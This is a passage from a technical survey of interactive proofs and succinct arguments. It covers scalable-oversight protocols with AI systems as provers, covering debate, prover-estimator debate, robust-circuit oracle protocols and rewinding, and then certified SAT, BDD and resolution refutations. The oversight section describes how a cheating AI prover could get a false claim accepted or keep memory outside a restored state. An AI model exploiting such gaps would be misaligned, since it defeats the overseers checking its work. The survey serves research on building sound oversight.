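If F is unsatisfiable, such a certificate exists, so G is satisfiable. If F is satisfiable, G may also be satisfiable, because false certificates exist, but no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an assignment that satisfies G. The user runs an efficient solver on F and then, if it finds no assignment, on G. An assignment for F proves that F is satisfiable, and one for G is strong evidence that F is not. If the solver finds neither, it has made a mistake on at least one of the two formulas.

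Solving G amounts to acting as the honest prover for F. When F is unsatisfiable, this takes time polynomial in D's running time on F, so the checker does not test the solver on a much harder problem. But a solver that quickly answers "unsatisfiable" for F may still fail to find the certificate. The method also requires single-message arguments that use a shared random string instead of a random oracle, and Micali only conjectured that these exist.

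In *SNARGs for P from LWE*, Choudhuri, Jain and Jin (2021) constructed succinct non-interactive arguments (SNARGs) for all deterministic polynomial-time computations. They assume that learning with errors (LWE) is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can solve systems of linear equations modulo a number when small random errors have been added. For a computation of T steps, the length of the random string, the length of the proof and the verifier's running time are all polylogarithmic in T. A prover can therefore certify a solver's polynomial-time run in one message without a random oracle.

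### Arguments from short propositional proofs

When the prover encodes a refutation instead of a run, it proves the NP claim "this formula has a refutation of at most L lines". For such claims, Kilian's four-message protocol needs only a collision-resistant hash function. Single-message versions, called succinct non-interactive arguments (SNARGs), are much harder to base on standard assumptions.

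*SNARGs under LWE via Propositional Proofs* (Jin, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) constructs SNARGs under LWE for NP problems whose false claims have short propositional proofs of falsity. The proof system is Extended Frege, which derives formulas line by line and can introduce new variables as abbreviations. Only the soundness argument uses the propositional proof. An honest prover never needs it, since a true claim has no proof of falsity. The SNARG's length grows polylogarithmically with the length of the propositional proof, while the string both parties share grows with the memory needed to check that proof.

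Claims that a formula has a refutation meet this condition when the formula is satisfiable. Every line that correctly follows from the formula's clauses is then true under a satisfying assignment, so no line can be a contradiction. For refutations in a simple system, this reasoning can be written as a short Extended Frege proof that the formula has no refutation. The SNARG thus protects the verifier from accepting a claim that a satisfiable formula has a refutation. An honest prover that has found a refutation needs time polynomial in its length. The guarantee is non-adaptive, meaning it covers cheaters who choose the false claim before they see the shared string.

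Later work extends the method to NP claims whose falsity may have no short proof. *Universal SNARGs for NP from Proofs of Correctness* (Jin, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) gives a single construction that is sound for any NP problem that has a two-message argument with short replies, provided Extended Frege has a short proof that honest provers succeed in that argument. Nobody has to know what that argument is. In particular, under LWE and the security of an encryption scheme that allows computing on encrypted data, the construction is sound if at least one hash function makes Micali's single-message proof sound.

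In *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*, Hsieh, Jain and colleagues (2026) cover all of NP with a different assumption. The 2024 construction is sound for any false claim whose falsity has a short Extended Frege proof, so a cheater can succeed only on false claims that lack one. A successful cheater's program would therefore help certify that a true formula has no short proof. Hsieh and colleagues assume that no such method of certification can be proved correct in a certain weak theory of arithmetic. They also assume LWE, a second standard cryptographic assumption, and that efficient algorithms can do without randomness.

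Neither extension reduces the work of finding a refutation. The honest prover in these SNARGs starts from a certificate, which for a universal claim is typically a refutation. Unless NP equals coNP, some refutations are too long for a polynomial-time prover even to write down.

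## Oversight protocols with AI systems as provers

AI developers want to check answers that nobody has time to work out, a problem known as scalable oversight. Some researchers treat it as an interactive proof in which an AI system is the prover and a person or a weaker program is the verifier. For a universal claim, their proposals differ in which party must do the heavy computation and what happens if that party fails to do it.

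### Debate about a universal claim

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides between them. Suppose the first system claims that a network is safe on every input. That system can wait, while its opponent has to name an input with an unsafe output. The judge runs the network once on that input. The judge accepts the claim if the output is safe or the opponent names no input.

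When the claim is true, neither debater has to compute anything, whereas the sum-check prover has to solve a #P counting problem. When the claim is false, the opposing debater has to find a counterexample, which is an NP search and probably much easier than counting.

But in a debate, the judge accepts a false claim if the opponent fails to find a counterexample. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier almost always rejects a false claim, however powerful the cheating prover is. In a debate about the small formula without its last clause, an opponent that guesses at random finds the only satisfying assignment with probability 1/8. With 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, the probability is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. An opponent that always found a counterexample in polynomial time would solve SAT in polynomial time. The limit on polynomial-time provers therefore applies to debate too, except that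 the hard computation is needed when the claim is false.

The opponent may also lack information. Suppose a developer picks a secret input, applies a one-way function to it, and builds a network that is unsafe exactly on inputs that the function maps to the same value. The developer knows a counterexample, but an opponent that has only the weights must invert the function to find one.

The search may be easier than most researchers have assumed. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) mentions two preprints from October 2026, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's model Claude, that claim to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Both are still under review. The hypothesis states that deciding formulas with three literals per clause takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. If it is false, so is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, and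 the search for such formulas would take 2^o(n) steps, far fewer than the sum-check prover's 2ⁿ but possibly still more than polynomial.

Longer debates cover claims with alternating quantifiers. If the claim is "for every fault there is a setting that keeps the valve closed", the opponent names a fault and the defender answers with a setting. Irving and colleagues proved that debate covers all of PSPACE, but they allowed the debaters unlimited computing power.

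### Debaters that run in polynomial time

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires both debaters to run in polynomial time. One debater writes out a computation, which may include human judgments, and the other disputes a step. The judge only has to check that step. The protocols cover every polynomial-time computation and need only a constant amount of human judgment.

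One of the paper's examples is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If the contract has 1,000 passages, the opponent can read them all and show a bad one to a human expert, who reads only that passage. The opponent can do this because the universal claim has only 1,000 cases. For a valve with 100 switches, a written record of an exhaustive check would have 2¹⁰⁰ lines. The paper lists as an open problem whether debate can guarantee the honest debater an efficient strategy without a polynomial-length record that people can verify.

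Debaters can avoid writing a long record by splitting a claim into parts and arguing about only one of them. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a weakness of this method, the obfuscated arguments problem, using primality testing as an example. Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. The third part is false, since 8,051 = 83 × 97. For a number with hundreds of digits, a fast primality test can tell the opponent that the claim is false, but finding the false part can be as hard as factoring the number, in which case the opponent can only guess which part to challenge.

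*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, asks the opponent to estimate the probability that each part of the first debater's argument is true. The first debater must then challenge one of these estimates. If no efficient algorithm can tell the false part from the others, the first debater doesn't know which estimate to challenge either, so the opponent can cast doubt on the whole argument without finding the flaw.

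The protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, under a stability assumption, which is roughly that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion. Universal claims with many parts may not meet this condition. For example, if a claim has 1,000 independent parts, raising the probability of each from 99.9% to 99.999% raises the probability that they all hold from 37% to 99%.

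### Human judgment as an oracle

In oversight, part of a computation may consist of questions to a person or a large database. Theorists model the person or database as an oracle whose inner workings nobody can inspect. A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for every oracle. The alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute argues that an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

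The sum-check protocol does not relativize. Its verifier ends by evaluating a polynomial at a point such as x = 5, y = 7 and z = 2. A person can judge how safe an input is only if it is made of zeros and ones.

Other single-prover protocols face a similar obstacle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no succinct argument can verify all computations that query a random oracle. This holds even if the prover and verifier interact and the argument only has to be sound against cheaters with limited computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain the idea with a computation whose output depends on every one of many oracle answers. The verifier would have to check all the answers, so it would save no work.

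A second prover removes this obstacle. Unlike Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs, Irving and colleagues' theorem on debate and PSPACE relativizes, because the opponent can direct the judge to the one oracle answer that matters. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that developers can rely on debate between two AI systems. It assumes that the systems have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. They find the last assumption especially worrying, and Guan and colleagues add that oversight is most important when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted. If a universal claim is false, the truthful debater has to be the opponent, and it must also be able to find a counterexample.

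### One prover and a robust computation

Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore return to a single prover and restrict the computation instead. They describe it as a circuit with ℓ oracle gates, each of which sends one question to the oracle. The circuit is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, if 700 of 1,000 people vote yes, the majority is still yes after any 150 voters change their votes. They find robustness a natural assumption for human judgment, since people make mistakes and an output that depends on a few answers would mean little.

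The simplest of their protocols for robust circuits is an interactive argument:

1. The honest prover runs the whole computation and records every question and answer.
2. It commits to the record with a hash tree and uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the circuit accepts if the oracle gates give the recorded answers.
3. The verifier opens 2/ε random entries and puts those questions to the oracle itself.

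If the circuit does not really accept, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong. All the checks then succeed with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. For ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the circuit has ten thousand oracle gates or a million.

Two other protocols are sound against all cheaters. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the prover uses an interactive proof of proximity to show that the circuit accepts, and GKR to show that the sampled questions are the right ones. If some questions depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends a checksum for each level of oracle gates, and the parties then work backwards through the levels.

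In all of these protocols, the honest prover runs in time polynomial in the circuit's size, but it needs the answers to all ℓ questions. An AI system cannot ask people a million questions for each proof, so in practice it would have to predict their answers. If each prediction is independently right with probability 99%, an honest system passes 200 checks with probability only about 13%. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* lists as open the corresponding question for debates in which the provers have only an approximately correct oracle.

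### Oracles that are low-degree polynomials

Chen, Kalai and Xi also give a protocol that does not require the circuit to be robust, but does require the oracle O to be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point of a large field. The prover constructs a polynomial G whose value at i is the i-th question, and a polynomial F with F(z) = O(G(z)). The prover commits to both and proves that the circuit accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, obtains G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and queries the oracle at G(u) to check that F(u) = O(G(u)).

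If any recorded answer is wrong, F and O(G) are different polynomials. With 1,000 questions and an oracle of degree 10, they agree at no more than 10,000 points. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the probability that a random point is one of these is at most about 3 in 10³⁵. The full protocol is sound only against cheaters with limited computing power, because it also uses cryptographic commitments.

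The table shows the resources the verifier uses in the four protocols, omitting logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the length of the questions and the cryptographic security level. The circuit has depth D, d levels of oracle gates and an input of length n. The first two protocols have error probability 2^(−σ).

| Setting | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds |
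|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust circuit, one level | all provers | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Robust circuit, d levels | all provers | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust circuit, any number of levels | provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |
| Low-degree oracle, any number of levels | provers with limited computing power | 1 | n | log n |

In the first two rows, the term εℓD can be large. With a million oracle gates, a depth of 100 and ε = 1%, εℓD is a million, so the verifier saves human judgments but little computing time. A circuit that is robust for ε = 1% is also robust for ε = 0.01%. Using the smaller value reduces εℓD to 10,000 but raises the number of questions from about 100σ to 10,000σ.

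Anyone can extend a database to a low-degree polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a new point generally depends on all the entries, and the verifier has to trust whoever computes it. A person cannot answer questions about such values, so this protocol suits databases better than human judgment. The protocol does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns random oracles. Barbara and colleagues note that recent work has constructed succinct arguments that relativize for some other kinds of oracle.

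### Rewinding the prover

A developer who controls the machine running an AI system can save the system's state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this to make the protocol for robust circuits more efficient. The verifier requests one entry of the prover's record, restores the system to its state just after it fixed the record, and then requests another. Because the restored state contains no trace of the earlier requests, the system's answers have to come from a single fixed record, as if it had committed to one with a hash tree.

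This protocol needs no cryptography and is sound against cheaters with unlimited computing power, but only if the system cannot store anything outside the saved state. The honest prover's time grows linearly with the circuit's size if ε is not too small.

In an experiment, the oracle was a classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. Each circuit queried it on up to 2²⁶ (67 million) random selections of pixels from one image and took a majority vote. The circuits were robust to changes in about 30% of the answers. The verifier needed a median of 80 oracle queries for the largest circuit and took about an eighth of the time of a direct evaluation. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct evaluation, but still less than a second.

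These figures are for favourable cases, because Guan and colleagues used only images for which a small version of the circuit was correct and robust. They also did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, although a large model would have to copy its state each time.

### Why "all" is not robust

The claim "all of these ℓ judgments say safe" corresponds to a circuit that joins ℓ oracle gates with "and". If every answer is "safe", changing one answer changes the output. The circuit is therefore ε-robust only when ε is less than 1/ℓ, which is too small to allow even one changed answer. This conclusion about universal claims follows from Chen, Kalai and Xi's definition, though they do not draw it themselves. It applies to an example in their introduction, the contract in which every passage has to be correct.

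The protocols still work for such a small ε, but they don't reduce the number of judgments needed. In a single run, Guan and colleagues' verifier samples (ln 6)/ε of the ℓ oracle gates, or all of them if (ln 6)/ε is larger than ℓ, which is always true when ε is less than 1/ℓ.

Asking several people and taking the majority answer, which Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest as a way to make a task robust, does not help much here. Suppose five people judge each of 1,000 passages. Three changed answers about the same passage can still change the result, so the circuit tolerates only two changes in 5,000. Guan and colleagues' verifier would sample 4,480 of the 5,000 answers, more than the 1,000 it would need if one person judged every passage. Asking more people about each passage increases the tolerated changes and the total number of answers in about the same proportion, so ε stays close to 1 in 2,000.

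For an arbitrary oracle, no single-prover protocol can do much better. Suppose the verifier asks at most q questions, and the honest prover convinces it with probability at least 2/3 when all ℓ answers are "safe". If one answer, chosen at random, becomes "unsafe", a cheating prover can behave as if nothing had changed. The verifier notices only if it asks about that answer, which has probability at most q/ℓ, so it still accepts with probability at least 2/3 − q/ℓ. Soundness allows at most 1/3, so q must be at least ℓ/3.

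This cheater needs no more computing power than the honest prover, so cryptographic assumptions do not help, and neither does rewinding. If a valve has 100 switches and a person judges each setting, the verifier would have to ask the person about at least a third of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings. In a debate, one question is enough if the opponent knows which one to ask. The sum-check protocol avoids the bound because its verifier has the formula and can evaluate the formula's polynomial at any point. A low-degree oracle gives the verifier a similar advantage.

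Spot checks can support the weaker claim that nearly all of the judgments are "safe". If 459 randomly chosen judgments are all "safe", the verifier can conclude with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the judgments are "unsafe". But if only one judgment in a million is "unsafe", 459 random checks have about a 0.05% chance of finding it. The verifier can choose and check these judgments without a prover, as Guan and colleagues note about the majority votes in their experiment. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers.

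## Measured provers built on SAT and BDD solvers

SAT solvers often refute formulas with far more variables than any truth table could cover. Solvers write down their refutations so that users can check them, but some fill hundreds of terabytes, too much for a client with a laptop to download or check. An interactive proof would avoid the download, but the provers in the literature would take far too long, as *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) points out. Those provers enumerate every assignment, so a solver might refute a formula in a second and then have to go through the whole truth table to convince the client.

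### Competitive protocols

*A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) calls a protocol competitive with an algorithm if the honest prover is slower than that algorithm by at most a polynomial factor on every input. If the algorithm takes T steps on a formula of length n, the prover may take up to nᶜ · T steps for some constant c. The constant matters in practice because, if the algorithm takes one second on a formula of length 1,000, the prover could take about 17 minutes with c = 1 and 12 days with c = 2.

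A prover that enumerates assignments is not competitive with any reasonable solver, as the chain of 100 variables shows.

Bellare and Goldwasser also used the word "competitive", for provers that have an oracle for the problem itself. The newer definition compares the prover with a named algorithm on the same formula. The prover may take exponential time wherever the algorithm does, so a protocol that meets this definition does not settle whether UNSAT has a competitive proof in the older sense.

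Micali's hash-tree arguments give a prover of this sort for every solver, but they are sound only against cheaters who cannot find hash collisions. The protocols for decision diagrams and for the Davis-Putnam procedure, described next, are sound against all cheaters, but each works with only one algorithm. Unlike in the protocol of Chen and colleagues, their verifiers' running time depends on the formula and not on the solver's memory.

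### A prover that uses decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a Boolean function as a graph. Each node tests one variable and has one exit for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends at "true" or "false". All paths test the variables in the same order, and identical parts of the graph appear only once. For example, the condition "an odd number of these 100 variables equal 1" has a truth table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows but a BDD with only 199 test nodes, because the BDD only has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd.

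Couillard and colleagues use the fact that a BDD also stores a polynomial compactly. A node that tests x and leads to u if x = 0 and to v if x = 1 stands for (1 − x) · u + x · v. The diagram for "x or y" therefore stands for (1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy. At x = 5 and y = 7 this equals −23, the clause's value in the sum-check example. The prover can find the polynomial's value at any point in one pass over the nodes, without adding up rows of a truth table.

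These polynomials are multilinear, meaning that no variable has an exponent above 1. When every variable is 1/2, a multilinear polynomial equals the average of its values on all zero-one inputs. (Modulo 101, 51 serves as 1/2, since 2 · 51 = 102 = 1.) For "x or y", this average is 3/4, because three of the four assignments satisfy the formula. A universal claim becomes the claim that the formula's multilinear polynomial is 0 when every variable is 1/2.

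The solver builds diagrams for the smallest parts of the formula and joins them, two at a time, until it has a diagram for the whole. The verifier goes through these steps in reverse, replacing a claim about a joined diagram with claims about its two parts. Joining two diagrams with "and" multiplies their polynomials, which can produce squares that the joined diagram's polynomial doesn't have. For "(x or y) and (not x)", the product is (x + y − xy)(1 − x), which contains x². Replacing x² with x doesn't change the product's value when x and y are 0 or 1, and it gives (1 − x)y, the polynomial of the joined diagram.

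The verifier checks this replacement with a random challenge. Suppose the current claim is that (1 − x)y equals −28 at x = 5 and y = 7. The prover sets y = 7, leaves x free and sends the product before the replacement, 7 − 13x + 6x². The verifier replaces x² with x, obtains 7 − 7x, and confirms that this is −28 at x = 5. The verifier then picks a new value for x, say 2, where the prover's polynomial equals 5. The prover gives −5 and −1 as the values of the two parts at x = 2 and y = 7, and their product is 5, as required.

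In a longer formula, the prover needs many such half-reduced polynomials, and computing them separately would take a lot of computation. The solver already produces them when it joins two diagrams. It works downwards one variable at a time, and the nodes it has not yet joined represent products of polynomials. After it has processed x, the unfinished diagram represents the product with x² replaced by x. So the prover only has to record the solver's intermediate states and evaluate them at the verifier's points.

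If the solver takes T steps on a formula with n variables, the prover answers all questions in about nT steps, or about T with the caching that Couillard and colleagues use in their program, blic. The verifier's time is about n² times the length of the formula. A cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 4n times the formula's length, divided by the size of the field. For 100 variables, a length of 1,000 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, this bound is about 2 in 10¹³.

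The protocol also covers quantified formulas, since "for every x" is the "and" of the cases x = 0 and x = 1. The tests used 172 false quantified formulas from a 2022 solver competition, with a limit of ten minutes each. Blic solved 96, while three established solvers solved 98, 91 and 87, the first without producing certificates. Certification took about 2.8 times as long as computing the diagrams, and the probability of successful cheating in a single run never exceeded 10^(−8.9).

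On a further family of formulas, which describe a domino game on boards of different sizes, blic competed with PGBDDQ, another BDD-based solver that writes conventional proofs. These are the results for the unsatisfiable versions:

| Board size | Solver | Solving and certifying | Data sent or stored | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | blic | 0.03 s | 1.2 MiB | 0.01 s |
| 10 | PGBDDQ | 3.7 s | 8.5 MiB | 3.8 s |
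| 20 | blic | 0.5 s | 12 MiB | 0.06 s |
| 20 | PGBDDQ | 83 s | 199 MiB | 79 s |
| 40 | blic | 25 s | 133 MiB | 1 s |
| 40 | PGBDDQ | 4,827 s | 7,468 MiB | 5,464 s |

PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, while blic is written in C++, which probably explains much of the difference in time. The difference in data is more informative, although PGBDDQ also stores its proofs in a wordy text format. The ratio grows from 7 at size 10 to 56 at size 40.

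Couillard and colleagues chose benchmarks on which BDDs are practical. They left out a competition track whose formulas have many variables, because BDD solvers do badly there without further optimization.

### A prover for the Davis-Putnam procedure

No modern SAT solver relies on BDDs. Most produce refutations that extend resolution, a rule that combines two clauses. Resolution derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". When the two clauses are just "x" and "not x", it derives the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies.

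The Davis-Putnam procedure from 1960 applies this rule to one variable at a time, in a fixed order. It forms every resolvent on the current variable, then deletes the clauses that contain that variable. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the empty clause remains at the end.

To certify such a run, Czerner and colleagues need an arithmetization in which the verifier can carry out a resolution step on polynomials. In their encoding, 0 stands for true. A clause becomes a product that is 0 if the clause holds, and the formula becomes the sum of its clauses. The usual translation turns the literal x into 1 − x and "not x" into x. With the other variables fixed at numbers, let *a* be the sum of what accompanies x in its clauses, *b* the same for "not x", and *c* the sum of the clauses without x. The formula's polynomial is then

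a(1 − x) + bx + c = (b − a)x + a + c

and after resolution it should be ab + c, because every clause with x meets every clause with "not x". The verifier sees only the two coefficients, b − a and a + c, and these do not determine ab + c. For example, a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 both give the polynomial x + 1, but the correct results are 1 and 2.

Encoding "not x" as x³ solves the problem. The values on zero-one inputs stay the same, since 0³ = 0 and 1³ = 1, but the polynomial is now bx³ − ax + (a + c), so the verifier can read off *a* and *b* separately and compute ab + c. Using x² would also separate them, but a resolvent that contains x twice contributes (1 − x)², which has its own x² term, and the verifier could not tell the two kinds of x² term apart when removing the duplicate.

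For the small formula, the polynomial is

(1 − x)(1 − y) + x³ + y³(1 − z) + z³

Removing x, y and z in turn leaves 1 − y + y³(1 − z) + z³, then 1 − z + z³, and finally 1, which stands for one empty clause. The verifier starts from this 1 and works backwards. The table leaves out the rounds for removing duplicates because this example has no duplicates. The actual protocol calculates modulo a large prime.

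| Variable | Honest prover's polynomial | Result of resolution | Challenge | New claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | z³ − z + 1 | 1 · 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 | 7 |
| y | −y³ − y + 9 | 1 · (−1) + 8 = 7 | 3 | −21 |
| x | x³ + 2x − 21 | (−2) · 1 − 19 = −21 | 5 | 114 |

Each of the three results matches the previous claimed value, as required. At x = 5, y = 3 and z = 2, the original polynomial is 8 + 125 − 27 + 8 = 114, so the verifier accepts. For a satisfiable formula, the last polynomial would be 0, and a cheating prover who claims any other number has to defend a false claim through every round.

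When there are many clauses, the number of empty clauses at the end can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, because the procedure keeps duplicates. The prover therefore picks a prime that does not divide this number, much as Shamir's prover does. The protocol has n(n + 1)/2 rounds, and no message has degree above 6.

Czerner and colleagues tested their program, icdp, on 108 unsatisfiable formulas from families that many solvers find hard, such as colouring and matching problems. The order of the variables affects how many clauses the procedure creates. With the best order, which always removes the variable that leaves the smallest formula, icdp solved 79 formulas within 20 minutes each. On these, acting as the honest prover slowed the procedure by a nearly constant factor. But the prover's memory use grew roughly quadratically, because the protocol runs backwards and icdp stores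 every intermediate formula.

The verifier gained much more in time than the prover lost. Working interactively, icdp's verifier checked the Davis-Putnam refutations of the 79 formulas about four orders of magnitude faster than a standard checker did.

Czerner and colleagues did not build a general-purpose prover, which goes through all assignments, but they estimated how many variables one could handle in the same 20 minutes. At 10 million assignments per second, a speed they considered generous, it could check 1.2 × 10¹⁰ assignments, enough for 33 variables, while icdp solved formulas with more than 50. At a billion assignments per second, the rate assumed earlier for sum-check, the limit would be 40 variables. The estimate does not cover sum-check provers that exploit a formula's structure.

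Kissat, a leading current SAT solver, was about five orders of magnitude faster than icdp. At that ratio, a formula that takes icdp 20 minutes takes kissat about 12 milliseconds. The standard checker needed at most 347 milliseconds for any of kissat's certificates, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for icdp's verifier. A client could therefore refute any of these formulas and check the result on its own machine in under a second. Czerner and colleagues add that a newer certificate format, LRAT, might eliminate even icdp's advantage in verification time. They attribute kissat's lead mainly to icdp's use of an old procedure, not to the overhead of interaction.

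### A prover for arbitrary resolution refutations

Davis-Putnam refutations are much longer than those that newer methods find. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, therefore present a protocol, ResCertify, that accepts any resolution refutation, however the solver found it. It treats the refutation as a numbered list. The small formula gives this one:

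| Line | Clause | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x or y | formula |
| 1 | not x | formula |
| 2 | not y or z | formula |
| 3 | not z | formula |
| 4 | y | lines 0 and 1 |
| 5 | z | lines 4 and 2 |
| 6 | empty clause | lines 5 and 3 |

The prover encodes the list in three multilinear polynomials, one for the clauses and two for the line numbers in the last column. The binary digits of a line number serve as variables, as those of a gate number do in GKR. The list is a valid refutation if it starts with the formula's clauses, contains the empty clause at the stated position, refers only to earlier lines, and derives each new clause from two others that imply it. Each condition becomes an expression in the three polynomials, and this expression must be 0 everywhere. The verifier checks all the expressions together at a random point, with a protocol much like the one for BDDs.

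At the end, the verifier needs the value of each of the three polynomials at a random point. In the other protocols, the verifier could compute the last value itself because that value depended only on the formula. These three values depend on the refutation, which may be far too long for the verifier to read. If the verifier asked the same prover for them, a cheating prover that remembered the conversation could invent three values that fit.

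ResCertify puts these questions to a second prover, which must not learn the first one's answers. The verifier can instead use a single prover that answers these questions with no memory of earlier ones. The hash tree in Kilian's protocol solves the same problem by fixing the prover's answers in advance. Restoring a prover's saved state before each question, as Guan and colleagues do, would also make it memoryless.

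The answers must also come from multilinear polynomials, or a cheating prover could choose an arbitrary value at every point. The verifier tests this by asking for values at points on random lines and checking that they are consistent. The test takes a number of questions proportional to n, and the prover may need to go through the whole refutation for each. For a refutation of length L, the provers' total time is therefore O(n · L). If the verifier trusts the answers to be multilinear and memoryless, one prover running in O(L) time is enough. In both cases, the verifier's time is proportional to the length of the formula plus log L.

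A verifier cannot check that two provers never communicate or that one of them has no memory. Czerner and colleagues therefore conclude that protocols relying on these conditions suit safety (guarding against a faulty solver) but not security (guarding against a deliberate cheat). Their implementation also leaves out the multilinearity test, so it assumes that the solver's output has the form of a resolution proof and checks only whether the proof is correct.

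The benchmarks were 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, most of them from a public collection. ResCertify finished within an hour on all but 16. The solver picosat supplied the refutations, and the prover took about 150 times as long as picosat took to find them. The prover has to evaluate the encoded refutation many times, while picosat writes it only once.

For the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a conventional checker for resolution proofs, and received about a thousandth as much data.

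### What small benchmarks can show

The theorems establish that the prover's overhead is polynomial, linear or constant, but they don't give the constants. The experiments measure them, and on formulas of this size all three programs have overheads that a patient user could accept. The constants should also hold for somewhat larger formulas, because the proofs show how the prover's time grows.

The benefits to the client are harder to judge. Interactive certification is meant for refutations that are too large to send, and none of the programs has handled one close to that size. Extrapolating from their data, Czerner and colleagues expect about 50 kilobytes of messages for a terabyte refutation, though they call this speculative. At 150 times the solver's time, the prover would need five months for a refutation that took a day to find.

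The comparisons between icdp and conventional checking include only formulas that icdp could solve, all of them tiny by the standards of modern solvers. Picosat and tracecheck are also no longer state of the art, and a prover for a faster solver might have a larger overhead relative to that solver's running time. No benchmark can show how a prover behaves on all formulas of a given length, and a solver's success on one family of formulas is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

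### The length of a refutation as the prover's cost

In ResCertify, the length of the refutation that the solver found determines the honest prover's time, rather than the number of assignments. The chain of 100 variables has 101 clauses, and 100 resolution steps refute it, so the prover works with a list of 201 lines. Universal claims with many variables can therefore be feasible to prove if their refutations are short.

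For the formulas "x and (not x) and F", the sum-check prover had to count the satisfying assignments of F. Resolution refutes these formulas in one step, by deriving the empty clause from x and "not x", and ResCertify's prover runs in time about proportional to the length of the formula. Icdp's prover can still take exponential time, because its version of the Davis-Putnam procedure continues until it has removed every variable, including those in F.

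The solver still has to find the refutation, and it may find one much longer than the shortest. For some formulas, even the shortest is too long to be practical. The pigeonhole formulas state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, this takes 110 variables and 561 clauses. Counting shows that this is impossible, but resolution cannot express the counting argument efficiently. Czerner and colleagues cite Armin Haken's 1985 theorem that the shortest resolution refutations of these formulas grow exponentially. A prover that has to encode a resolution refutation faces this growth regardless of its solver or hardware. This applies to icdp and ResCertify, but the theorem does not cover blic, which joins diagrams instead of resolving clauses.

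The abbreviations in Extended Frege allow short refutations of the pigeonhole formulas. DRAT, the proof format that most modern solvers write, allows such abbreviations too. Czerner and colleagues sketch how to adapt ResCertify to reverse unit propagation, a more compact relative of resolution in which each line may depend on up to n + 1 earlier lines, but they have no protocol for DRAT. A solver can therefore produce a short DRAT refutation of a pigeonhole formula, but ResCertify's prover cannot use it.

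## Which properties of a neural network an efficient prover can establish

Many useful claims about a neural network are easier to prove than UNSAT. Proving what a network does on one input takes a limited multiple of the time needed to run it, whereas proving a claim about all inputs can take exponential time. The table lists six kinds of claim, where k is the number of undecided ReLU nodes, which are active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others.

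| Claim | Honest prover's work | Verifier's work | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output on one input | tens to about a thousand times one run | milliseconds to seconds | all other inputs |
| The outputs on a list of N inputs | at most N times as much | at most N times as much | inputs not on the list |
| A failure rate below one in a million, at 95% confidence | about 3 million runs, each with a proof if the verifier cannot run the network | choosing the inputs and judging the outputs | rare failures and inputs that an attacker picks |
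| A bound for all inputs, found by bound propagation | a few runs' worth | the same, or less with a proof | true bounds that the method misses |
| A bound for all inputs, found by splitting cases | up to 2ᵏ cases | one pass over a certificate with up to 2ᵏ parts | claims that need too many cases |
| An arbitrary universal claim | exponential in the worst case, as far as anyone knows | polynomial, with the sum-check protocol | nothing, if the prover finishes |

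The order is only rough. Three million runs take more computation than one pass of bound propagation, but sampling works for every network, while bound propagation often fails.

### The output on one input

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) describes an interactive proof for a client who pays a cloud server to run a neural network and fears that the server will run one that needs less computation. The protocol covers networks that use only addition and multiplication, which excludes ReLU because max(0, v) is not a polynomial. Ghodsi and colleagues tested it on three- and four-layer networks, which reached 99.4% accuracy on handwritten digits and 75.2% on a speech recognition task.

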